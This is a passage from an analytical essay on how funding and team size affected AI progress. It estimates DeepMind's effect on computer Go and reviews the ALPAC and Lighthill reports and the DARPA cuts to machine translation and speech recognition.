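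The true delay was probably shorter than that. Programmers improve such a method by playing thousands of test games, which would have taken far too long in 1993. Kocsis and Szepesvári also built on mathematical work from outside computer Go, about choosing between uncertain options, that appeared only in 2002. More funding would mainly have raised the chance that somebody returned to Brügmann's idea in the late 1990s, when faster machines were making it worthwhile. Two to five years seems a reasonable estimate of the time saved, though nobody can say whether a better-funded field would have spent the money on random games or on hiring more people to write rules.

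### The slowdown before 2014

Gains from the new method later slowed. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that progress had been slower over the previous few years, although they still expected programs to match the best players eventually. They planned to add small amounts of Go knowledge to the random games, such as a preference for moves that save stones from immediate capture.

Coulom was less hopeful in *How many chess programmers are turning to Go?*, a forum discussion from around October 2014. He thought the top programs had barely improved in the past year or two, and that Go still needed "a few more big ideas". That month Crazy Stone played a match without a handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, and lost after winning the first game.

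By then researchers had published Monte Carlo tree search, and anyone could read Fuego's code. Several people with experience writing strong chess programs had also tried Go. This suggests that lack of attention was not the only reason Go programs were weak.

Coulom's complaint about missing ideas does not show whether a larger team would have done better. Crazy Stone and its main rival, Zen, were still the work of one or two people each. A program can stop improving because its method is near its limit or because its author has no time to try a very different one, and the complaint fits both explanations.

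## AlphaGo: what DeepMind's resources added

In October 2014 Coulom said that Go still needed some big ideas. One came that December, when two groups reported that a deep neural network trained on human games could pick good moves without any search. One group was Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh. The other included Chris Maddison, Aja Huang and David Silver, who went on to build AlphaGo. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none.

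### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but guided it with two neural networks, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. One of them, the policy network, gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. Its most accurate version predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from another group.

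The value network estimates who will win from a position. Training it on human games failed, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. The team therefore improved a copy of the policy network by having it play earlier versions of itself. This copy then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned from one position in each.

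When AlphaGo chooses a move, it works down the tree from the current position, each time following the move with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability the policy network gives it, n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N is the total number run from that position. DeepMind set c to 5. After 100 simulations, an untried move with a probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of 10, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.05, so the search soon tries the likely move and may never try the unlikely one.

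AlphaGo evaluates a position at the edge of its search tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. On a single machine, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,890 with both methods. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the simulated games.

### What went into it

The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, which fits Brundage's figure of 15 to 20 people. According to its list of contributions, eight worked on the search and twelve on the networks, with some overlap. Writing Go knowledge by hand had been hard to divide among a team, but DeepMind's staff could develop the networks and search in parallel and then combine them.

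The game records gave DeepMind little advantage, because other groups could get them too. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) used a public collection of about 170,000 KGS games for Facebook's program, darkforest, while DeepMind used 160,000.

DeepMind used 50 GPUs to train the first policy network for three weeks, improve it through self-play for a day, and train the value network for a week, which comes to about 1,450 GPU-days. Playing the 30 million games would have added roughly 330 more if each game lasted 200 moves and each move took 4.8 milliseconds, the paper's figure for running the network once. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, the total would be about $43,000.

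Fifteen people at $200,000 a year, the same guess as for IBM's chess team, would cost $3 million a year. The paper gives no figure for trial runs, but even if they used ten times as much compute as the final training, salaries would have been the larger expense. DeepMind's main advantage was probably having many skilled people it could assign to one game.

AlphaGo also used a lot of hardware while playing. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 176 GPUs. The often-quoted figure of 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs is for the largest version DeepMind tested, which was only 28 Elo points stronger and would have won about 54% of games against it. For the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind switched to 48 TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks and did not yet offer to outsiders.

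### How much of the jump came from hardware

Brundage argued that people should be somewhat less surprised by AlphaGo once they accounted for the hardware, data and effort behind it. He found no earlier program that ran on more than about 36 CPUs, and Facebook's was the only one he was sure used GPUs. AlphaGo's smallest version used 48 CPUs and one GPU, and he thought it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best commercial programs. More hardware then took the same program from amateur to professional strength. Comparing the large version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore mixed the effect of better methods with the effects of a much bigger computer and team.

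The ratings in the Nature paper allow a check on this argument.

| Player | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo without either network | 48 CPUs | 1,457 |
| AlphaGo's policy network without search | Not comparable | 1,517 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| Smallest complete AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo with a second GPU | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 |
| Single-machine AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
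| Fan Hui | None | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo in the Fan Hui match | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| Largest AlphaGo tested | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3,168 |

The smallest AlphaGo, with one GPU, was rated 252 Elo points above Crazy Stone, enough to win about 81% of games. It had two seconds a move in these tests, while Crazy Stone had five. A second GPU added 557 points, more than all the further hardware up to the largest version, probably because one GPU had to run both networks and could not keep up with the search. A hobbyist could have bought the two-GPU machine, on which AlphaGo would have beaten Crazy Stone in about 99% of games.

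Brundage was right that hardware alone covered the range from amateur to professional, but most of it came from one cheap component. A single machine with eight GPUs was about as strong as Fan Hui. The two networks together added more than 1,400 Elo points on that machine, while spreading the program over about 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs added 250. The networks were the main reason the program reached professional strength, although they would have been useless without GPUs to run them.

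The policy network was also strong by itself. It beat Pachi, the best open-source program, in 55% of games, and the copy improved by self-play won 85% against a weaker setting of Pachi. But it won only 8% against Crazy Stone. These results contradict Brundage's claim that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without Monte Carlo tree search. The version that outperformed them still searched the tree and left out only the simulated games.

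Hardware mattered more against the very best players. Brundage put Lee Sedol's rating at around 3,500, so the October version would have won only about 11% of games against him. Brundage extended the trend in DeepMind's tests from two seconds a move to about five minutes and found that the extra thinking time might be enough to close the gap. That is a 150-fold increase, or about seven doublings, and the larger versions had gained roughly 50 points per doubling. DeepMind also spent the five months before the match improving the program, with Fan Hui's help, so it is unclear how much hardware contributed.

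Brundage's doubts about running these algorithms ten or twenty years earlier are reasonable for superhuman play, but a rich funder who knew the method might have reached professional strength in 2005. If GPU computation cost 16 times as much then, the final training would have cost about $700,000 instead of $43,000, and matching the eight-GPU machine would have taken about 128 GPUs. Programming the GPUs of that time would have been a serious obstacle. Still, not knowing the method would have held back a wealthy laboratory in 2005 more than the price of chips would have.

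### Professional Go with the methods of 2006

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, challenged imagined opponents to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the technology of 2006. The challenge, from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), was a test of how far computing power can replace better methods. He was attacking a forecast in which Ajeya Cotra, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, treated algorithmic progress as a steady fall in the compute needed for a given result. Scott Alexander quoted the challenge in a review, extracts of which appear in *AlphaGo*, an index page for Alexander's blog.

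He took the forecast to imply a fiftyfold gain in efficiency between 2006 and 2021, or one doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, efficiency would have grown about 13-fold in the ten years up to AlphaGo.

Nobody seems to have tested whether more compute alone could have brought a Go program without neural networks up to Fan Hui's level, but the version of AlphaGo without networks suggests an answer. It was 1,451 Elo points weaker than Fan Hui. Earlier Go programs gained 100 points each time their compute doubled. At that rate, sixteen times as much compute would have added only 400 points, and matching Fan Hui would have taken about 23,000 times as much as the program's 48 CPUs could supply.

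The answer changes if "AlphaGo's computing power" refers to the whole match system. Suppose one GPU does as much calculation as 100 CPUs. The Fan Hui version then had about 390 times the compute of the 48-CPU machine, and 16 times that would be about 6,300 times. If every doubling of compute still added 100 points, the old method would reach about 2,700, which is close to professional strength. In practice the gains shrank long before that point, and the programs of 2006 were weaker than this stripped-down AlphaGo, so the old methods would very probably fail.

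Failure would be evidence that funders could not always have gotten an AI result ten years early by buying more chips, but it would not show that hardware was unimportant. In a comment on the essay, Mark Xu suggested that more compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range, and that better algorithms mainly extend this range. Carl Shulman added that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, as Monte Carlo methods would have on Brügmann's PC.

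Paul Christiano reported a similar pattern for chess in the same discussion. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, and modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. Measured at the 1995 level of play, hardware had improved more than software. But nobody could scale the old software up to the 2015 level, so reaching it required new software.

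### What forecasters assumed about effort

Forecasts made before AlphaGo ranged from a few years to many decades, and few specified how many people would be working on Go.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date | Effort assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Schaeffer, 2001 | Many decades | 2030s or later | Not stated |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, 2007 | Within ten years | By 2017 | A full-scale project after early student work |
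| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011 | Four years | 2015 | Implicitly, the existing small teams |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014 | About ten years | 2024 | Not stated, but new ideas needed |
| Michael Bowling, early 2015 | Five years at most | By 2020 | Not stated |
| Game-AI researchers, about 2015 | Sooner with a concerted effort | None given | Google or a similar organisation |

Schaeffer, who wrote a champion draughts program, made his forecast before Monte Carlo tree search existed. After the Fan Hui match, The Conversation quoted him and added that the result had still seemed at least ten years away.

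Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, gave the most detailed plan in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). He proposed searching Go as Deep Blue had searched chess, with stronger pruning to keep the tree to a similar size. Judging each final position would require searching another 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions to work out which stones could survive, so he wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Newer chips would provide a factor of 100, running 480 of them together would provide another 100, and ten more years of chip progress would provide the last 100.

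Go programmers had reason to doubt this. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* argued that deciding which stones will survive can be as hard as the original problem, and that Monte Carlo methods looked more promising. AlphaGo won within the ten years Hsu had predicted, but not in the way he expected. According to Silver and colleagues, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

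Yamashita's date was nearly right, although progress slowed before 2014 and the small teams fell behind the trend he had extended. Coulom made his forecast after the slowdown and shortly before the neural-network papers. He might well have chosen an earlier date if he had seen them first, so the eight years between the date he forecast and the actual result are too long an estimate of the delay that DeepMind avoided.

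The game-AI researchers' view is the most relevant because it directly concerns effort. Brundage, who heard it from Alex Champandard, gave no date or size for the effect. None of these people gave separate forecasts with and without a large company's involvement, so nobody can calculate the delay by comparing them.

### The rivals before AlphaGo's publication

Rival programs give better evidence, especially those that were improving before DeepMind published the AlphaGo paper in January 2016. Clark and Storkey's network, developed at Edinburgh, played at an estimated 4 to 5 kyu, according to Tian and Zhu. Maddison's was stronger, but it won only 11% of games against Pachi when Pachi ran 100,000 simulations a move. Since Clark and Storkey had the same basic idea as Maddison's team at the same time, computer Go would probably have adopted neural networks soon without DeepMind.

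Facebook started a few months later with a very small team. *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017) names Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu as darkforest's main developers and dates the start of their work to May 2015. They trained their network to predict the next three moves instead of one. This hardly changed its accuracy on the next move, but it raised its win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points.

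Training took little hardware. The network played well after about two weeks on four GPUs, and after a longer run it matched the 57% accuracy of DeepMind's network. Without search it ranked 3 dan on KGS. With tree search and 44 GPUs it reached 5 dan, about level with the best programs other than AlphaGo. A version with 64 GPUs came third in a tournament in January 2016, and Tian and Zhu wrote that only a fault in its time management had kept it from first place.

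With access to Facebook's hardware, two people had caught up with the field in about eight months, but they had no value network. They planned to train one network to choose moves and another to judge positions, though the version of their paper that says so also cites AlphaGo, so they may have taken the idea from DeepMind. Their progress was independent of the AlphaGo paper, but it drew on earlier DeepMind work, because they had borrowed from Maddison's 2014 paper, including its dataset and its way of giving the network a player's strength as an input.

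Zen was improving too. Brundage reported that an experimental version briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS in January 2016, apparently thanks to neural networks.

### The rivals that used DeepMind's methods

Once DeepMind had published the method, others needed much less time. Dwango, a Japanese internet company, announced in March 2016 that it would back Zen's developers, and the new version became known as DeepZenGo. In November it lost 2–1 to Cho Chikun, a former champion who was then 60. In March 2017 it beat Iyama Yuta, Japan's leading player, but lost to the Chinese and Korean professionals at the same event.

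Later programs copied the simpler design of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play, without human games, as the historian Hansen Hsu explains in *AI and Play, Part 2* (2020). DeepMind followed it with a more general version, AlphaZero.

| Program | Date and strength | Compute | DeepMind method used |
|---|---|---|---|
| darkforest with search | January 2016: 5 dan on KGS | 4 GPUs to train, 44 to play | The 2014 network only |
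| DeepZenGo | March 2017: beat one top professional, lost to two | 4 GPUs to play in November 2016; training compute unclear | AlphaGo |
| Leela Zero | Begun October 2017; superhuman by late 2018 | Volunteers' computers | AlphaGo Zero |
| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | May 2018: announced as superhuman | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks to train | AlphaZero |
| KataGo | February 2019: stronger than ELF OpenGo | Fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days to train | AlphaZero, with improvements |

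Leela Zero shows how useful a published method was to people with almost no money. Its author, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, estimated that repeating DeepMind's training on one ordinary computer would take about 1,700 years, so he asked volunteers to share the work. Facebook's 2,000 GPUs still gave it a large advantage. In spring 2018, its program ELF OpenGo won 198 of 200 games against Leela Zero and all 20 of its games against four leading Korean professionals.

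That advantage did not last. By 2019, one programmer with an employer willing to lend some GPUs could train a superhuman Go program. David Wu reported that the improvements in his program, KataGo, cut training compute about fiftyfold compared with ELF OpenGo. KataGo needed at most 570 GPU-days, about a third of the estimate for the original AlphaGo, although KataGo's GPUs were newer and faster.

The replication lag after the Lee Sedol match was 26 months for ELF OpenGo and just under three years for KataGo. Both programs depended on research that DeepMind had paid for and published, so these lags show how quickly others could follow DeepMind. Without DeepMind, the first victory could have come later than either program did.

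### How far DeepMind moved the date

The Go programs of January 2016 are the best starting point for an estimate, because their developers had not yet read how AlphaGo worked. Silver and colleagues equate one KGS rank at this level with about 230 Elo points, more than a rank is worth among weaker amateurs. Crazy Stone was ranked 6 dan and rated 1,929, so Zen's brief 7-dan rank corresponds to a rating of roughly 2,160. Lee Sedol was rated about 3,500, nearly six ranks above Zen.

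Over the previous three decades, Go programs had gained about one rank a year. At that pace, one would have reached Lee Sedol's level in late 2021. Neural networks had recently made progress much faster, and darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months, though from a lower starting point. At three ranks a year, a program would have reached his level by the start of 2018.

The slow estimate is probably too slow, because Facebook was already working on Go, cheap GPUs were widely available, and programmers had been trying to make neural networks judge Go positions since the 1990s. The fast estimate assumes that someone would soon have found a method as good as AlphaGo's value network and had the staff to make it work with tree search. DeepMind therefore probably brought the victory forward by two to five years, most likely three.

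The cost formula gives a similar answer. DeepMind had about ten times as many people working on Go as Facebook did. At the halving time for image recognition, a tenfold gap in resources means a delay of 2.9 years. The agreement is only a loose check, because DeepMind also had to invent the method.

If Google or Facebook had assigned a dozen people to Go in DeepMind's place, the delay might have been only a year or two. If DeepMind had kept to a team of two, its researchers would still have had the 2014 network and their experience of computer Go, so a delay of one to three years seems likely. The delay would have been longest if no large company had taken an interest, because university researchers and the developers of Zen and Crazy Stone would have had to find and test the remaining ideas themselves.

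## Machine translation and speech recognition after the American cuts of the 1960s

Rich companies took up chess and Go after small teams had worked on them for years, whereas US government agencies began funding machine translation in the 1950s and had largely stopped by the end of the 1960s. The agencies also cut most of their funding for speech recognition in the mid-1970s. Both fields eventually succeeded with statistical methods, so how much the cuts delayed them depends largely on whether steady funding would have produced those methods sooner. A common view is that the cuts set both fields back by decades.

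### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American agencies that funded machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them on it. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, chaired the committee, which published its report in November 1966.

The committee decided at the outset that machine translation had to save money or meet a practical need, and could not be supported as basic research. It also considered only the American government's need to read Russian documents, as Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC*. Machine translation was unlikely to win support by those criteria, because translators were plentiful. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to edit and prepare the output, while outside contractors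 could take as little as 65 days.

ALPAC also ran an experiment on translation quality, and from the results it assumed that people took twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation. Including the cost of that time, it calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

The committee was less fair when it judged progress. It compared samples from four recent systems with sentences from a 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. But the 1954 program could handle only a small set of chosen sentences, while the newer systems were translating ordinary scientific text. Two of the newer systems were also still prototypes.

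ALPAC estimated government spending over ten years at about $20 million. Hutchins thinks that American research on machine translation received only $12–13 million of this, because the total included other linguistics, work abroad and probably a lot of computer equipment. ALPAC's nine recommendations were practical, such as measuring translation quality, reducing delays and producing better reference works for human translators. In a covering letter, Pierce also asked the National Science Foundation to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, on a fairly large scale. However, most of the funded work on language processing was machine translation, so cuts to machine translation affected most language-processing research.

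Hutchins says the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. Yet several government-supported projects had finished before it appeared, at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the report criticised, had received no government funding since 1963. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. The report probably did most of its damage by discouraging new projects. Hutchins writes that an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful" for years afterwards.

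### Pierce's letter and DARPA's speech programme

In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to an acoustics journal. He argued that people follow speech largely by guessing from what they already know, so a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He also called work in the field "an experience, not an experiment", complaining that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything reliable from them.

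Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition*, writes that the research resumed several years later under Itakura, a researcher sent by the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, considers the letter even more damaging than the ALPAC report, because most American companies and universities then avoided the field or kept to limited problems, such as recognising a few separate words from one speaker.

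Despite the letter, and against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Speech Understanding Research in 1971. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), it had $3 million a year for five years, more than twice the yearly sum Hutchins estimates for machine translation. Lawrence Roberts, who started it, wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers proposed 1,000 words on a restricted subject, from a limited number of people in a quiet room.

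Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target in 1976 and may have exceeded it. It followed many possible sentences at once and dropped the unlikely ones, a technique known as beam search. But DARPA had not settled the details of the test when the programme began, and some of its managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA dropped a planned five-year continuation while it was cutting back on academic AI generally.

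The dispute was hard to settle because vocabulary size is a poor guide to difficulty. If the rules of a task allow only a few words at each point in a sentence, a recogniser has an easy choice even with 1,000 words in its dictionary. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the recogniser must choose between at each step. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives a perplexity of 2 for the DARPA task and 7 for his own group's first task at IBM. He was describing a rival project more than thirty years later, so these figures need some caution.

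This programme ended seven years after Pierce's letter, and DARPA did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984, about eight years later.

### What IBM did in the meantime

IBM had an odd reason for starting speech research in 1972. According to Jelinek, the company worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everything customers wanted, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing power. Jelinek had spent ten years on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. He treated speech in the same way, as a message that noise had distorted. The recogniser had to find the word sequence W that gave the highest value of:

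P(A | W) × P(W)

Here A is the recorded sound. P(A | W) is the probability of that sound if the speaker said W, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W in the first place. Suppose a recording sounds twice as much like "we nailed the letter" as "we mailed the letter", but people say the second fifty times as often. The second sentence is then 25 times as likely to be what the speaker said.

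IBM calculated the first probability with hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. The technique came from government-sponsored research on codes in the 1960s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. Two students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, had also used it in a system called Dragon. Jelinek thought Dragon was clearly the best recogniser in DARPA's programme, and IBM hired both Bakers. DARPA had paid for some early work on the method that later succeeded, although most of the groups it funded relied on stored sound patterns and hand-written rules.

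For the second probability, IBM estimated the chance of each word given the two before it by counting how often the three appeared together in text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, so most of them never appear in any collection of text that IBM could have used. The program filled the gaps by mixing in the frequencies of pairs and single words.

In the late 1970s, the Bakers' program at IBM needed about an hour on a mainframe to recognise one sentence of continuous speech. Jelinek's group therefore settled for an easier task, in which the speaker paused after every word and the system, named Tangora, learned each speaker's voice separately. The group had promised IBM's management nearly instant recognition by 1984, and it met that goal.

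| System | Date | Vocabulary | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's target, which Harpy roughly met | 1976 | 1,000 words | Continuous speech, few speakers, one subject |
| The Bakers' program at IBM | Late 1970s | 1,000 words | Continuous speech, an hour per sentence |
| Tangora, IBM | 1984 | 5,000 words | Pauses between words, one known speaker |
| Sphinx, Carnegie Mellon | 1988 | About 1,000 words | Continuous speech from new speakers, in real time |
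| Dragon NaturallySpeaking | 1997 | 23,000 words | Continuous dictation on a PC |

Few people outside IBM followed its example before the mid-1980s, and a lack of money was only part of the reason. Many linguists accepted Noam Chomsky's 1957 argument that statistics could not explain grammar, and AI researchers preferred logic. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and feeling sure that his approach could not be useful. If the government had kept funding language research through the 1970s, people who shared Moore's view would probably have received much of the money.

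### The common task method

DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, and in 1986 Charles Wayne started a new programme there that adopted IBM's way of testing, which became known as the common task method. DARPA defined a task, such as transcribing sentences that people had read aloud, and gave every group the same recordings to train on. At regular intervals, all the groups ran their systems on new recordings, and a program scored the results by a rule known to everyone beforehand.

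The usual measure for speech recognition was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said. A program that gets one word wrong and omits another in a 20-word sentence has an error rate of 10%.

This dealt with the problem that had ended the earlier programme, since nobody could argue afterwards about what the test should have been. It also met part of Pierce's criticism by making the work an experiment, because a researcher could change one component, rerun the test and see whether the errors fell. DARPA's managers could show their superiors that error rates were falling even when no product was ready. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) claims that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

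Researchers disliked the frequent tests at first, and Liberman says some felt they were back in kindergarten. But good ideas spread quickly because everyone could see which system had won, and groups without DARPA contracts, including AT&T and Cambridge University, also took part. Critics in the National Research Council's history objected that groups may have tried a narrower range of approaches once they were all copying the current winner.

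In 1987 Jelinek told DARPA that American researchers needed a large shared collection of text. He thought IBM should not hold it, because publishers would charge such a rich company far too much for the rights. The University of Pennsylvania hosted the Linguistic Data Consortium instead.

It is hard to say how much of the later progress came from the common task method, because other changes happened at about the same time. A summary in Interactive AI Magazine of an article by Liberman and Wayne also credits several years of steady funding, larger collections of data and faster computers.

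### Statistical translation

IBM's researchers first published on statistical translation in 1988, applying the same formula there and in better-known papers of 1990 and 1993. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of P(F | E) × P(E). P(E) is higher for good English, and IBM could estimate it by counting words, as it did for speech. Estimating P(F | E) requires knowing which French words tend to correspond to which English ones.

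A program can learn this from sentences that people have already translated. Suppose "la loi" is paired with "the law" and "la taxe" with "the tax". At first, "la" could correspond to any of the three English words. But "la" and "the" appear together both times, so the program gives that pairing a higher probability, which makes "loi" more likely to mean "law" and "taxe" more likely to mean "tax". It then goes through all the sentences again with the updated probabilities, repeating until the probabilities settle. Nobody has to write rules or a dictionary, but the program needs a huge number of translated sentences and enough computing power to go through them many times.

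The sentences came from the Canadian parliament, which publishes its debates in English and French. Canada paid for these translations because it is bilingual, and no research funder could easily have afforded to commission them. In 1989 IBM gave other researchers its version of the records, with matching sentences already paired. DARPA soon had its own translation programme. *The DARPA Methodology* (Doddington, 1992) describes the programme's aim as revolutionary technology for translating without human help, which was almost the reverse of what ALPAC had recommended.

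### Did the cuts cost decades?

The length of the gap is the best evidence for a long delay. According to Hutchins, machine translation went without substantial American government support for about twenty years, and the new method appeared within a few years of DARPA's return to language research. Church (2007), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, blames the arguments of Pierce and other critics for severe funding winters in both fields. But Church says ALPAC recommended long-term research in computational linguistics, so the gap would have been smaller if the government had fully followed its advice.

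Places that kept funding machine translation offer a rough test of whether the American cuts delayed progress. Hutchins says progress continued in Europe and Japan while American research turned inward. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, developed a commercial system called Systran, which the European Commission began using in the 1970s. In Canada, a program from the University of Montreal was translating weather forecasts by the end of that decade. Users in these places got working systems sooner than they would have if their governments had also cut funding. But the systems relied on hand-written rules and dictionaries, and the Canadian one worked because weather forecasts use few words and sentence types. Despite steadier funding, none of these countries was the first to develop statistical machine translation.

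IBM's history is also evidence against the idea that the cuts delayed statistical translation by decades. Its speech group had money, good computers and the right mathematics from the early 1970s, but did not publish on statistical translation until 1988. ALPAC may have contributed to that wait, since it had badly damaged machine translation's reputation.

The shortage of text was less of an obstacle than it seems. Church and a colleague recalled that researchers in the early 1980s considered a collection of one million words large. But a typist at 50 words a minute could have copied ten million words in about 3,300 hours, or less than two working years. Even a modest grant would have paid for copying that much text from existing translations in two languages. Hardly anyone wanted to spend money on this because few researchers believed that counting words would help.

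Computing power was a much harder limit. If the price of calculation halved every two to two and a half years, IBM's translation work of 1990 would have cost about 800 to 4,000 times as much in 1966. Speech recognition that took an hour per sentence in the late 1970s was about 700 times too slow, assuming a sentence lasts five seconds. If computers doubled in speed every two years, faster hardware alone would have taken 19 years to close that gap, until the late 1990s. In 1993 the Bakers, who had left IBM and founded Dragon Systems, realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous dictation. They began developing it for PCs and released it in 1997. PCs cost far less than IBM's mainframe, so better methods must have helped too, but more research funding could not have put such a product on people's desks in 1980.

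The cuts probably delayed laboratory results more than products. Sphinx appeared four years after DARPA's money returned and twelve years after Harpy. Running it would have cost about eight times as much in 1982 as in 1988, which a well-funded laboratory might have afforded, and 32 times as much in 1978. If DARPA had continued its speech programme in 1976, a system like Sphinx might therefore have come three to six years earlier.

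The cuts could have delayed statistical translation by anywhere from nothing to about ten years. The ten-year estimate assumes that the government would otherwise have funded researchers who counted words, an approach most experts then thought was a mistake. If it had kept funding the kind of work ALPAC reviewed, American agencies would probably have had better rule-based systems by the late 1970s, and the statistical method would have arrived at about the same time.

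## The cuts of the 1970s and the large government programmes of the 1980s

In the 1970s Britain cut its support for AI, and the American military began to demand practical results from laboratories it had previously left alone. Within ten years Japan, the United States and Britain had each started a large new programme in advanced computing. If money was the main limit on AI progress, the cuts should have slowed it and the new programmes should have sped it up.

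### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow and aircraft noise. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked him to review AI although he had never worked in it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) wrote that the council asked for the review because it was receiving more grant applications from the field. The council published his report in 1973, together with comments from other scientists.

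Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as machines for factory work, and of using computers to study the brain. The third part lay between these two and consisted of attempts to build robots and general-purpose intelligent programs, which he thought had mostly disappointed. One of his technical objections was the combinatorial explosion, the multiplying of possibilities that also limits how far chess and Go programs can search. He thought it quickly cancelled the benefit of faster machines in programs that prove theorems.

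The report threatened Donald Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, the leading British centre for AI. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing the laboratory's funding. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), which draws on Lighthill's papers, is more cautious. It shows that the council gave Lighthill an early steer, but also that he had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and adds that the council was worried about costs.

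The report is therefore poor evidence that British AI had run out of ideas. It may also have mattered less than people often assume, because a council that already wanted to spend less on Michie's laboratory could have found another reason to do so.

AI at Edinburgh survived, with Michie in a smaller role. In 1977 David Warren, a researcher there, completed a compiler that made the logic-programming language Prolog fast enough for serious work. Japan later built a programme around logic programming. Such research needed little equipment, so the cuts probably did more harm to robotics. In 1982 Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, according to Agar. Lighthill still maintained that year that his report had helped AI there to flourish. British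 robotics may have lost several years, but that is a guess without budgets from before and after 1973.

### From laboratories to projects in the United States

During the 1960s the American military's research agency, ARPA, gave generous grants to a few AI laboratories without requiring them to compete formally or promise specific results. Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI.

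Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in November 1969, during the Vietnam War. It restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, around the time the agency added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. The National Research Council gives a firmer date, tying the amendment to the defence authorisation act for 1970.

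ARPA had also begun to manage AI more tightly. Lawrence Roberts, who took over its computing office in 1969, gave AI a separate budget, so the office had to defend the spending and ask researchers for interim reports. After Lighthill's report, the Defense Department set up a panel to review DARPA's AI work, and DARPA then moved money from robotics to projects with a defined military purpose. The shift hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built Shakey, a robot that planned its own movements. DARPA also let its speech programme end in 1976.

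The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much. Researchers at these three main laboratories lost freedom more than money. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said that Lighthill's report had not affected America at all.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

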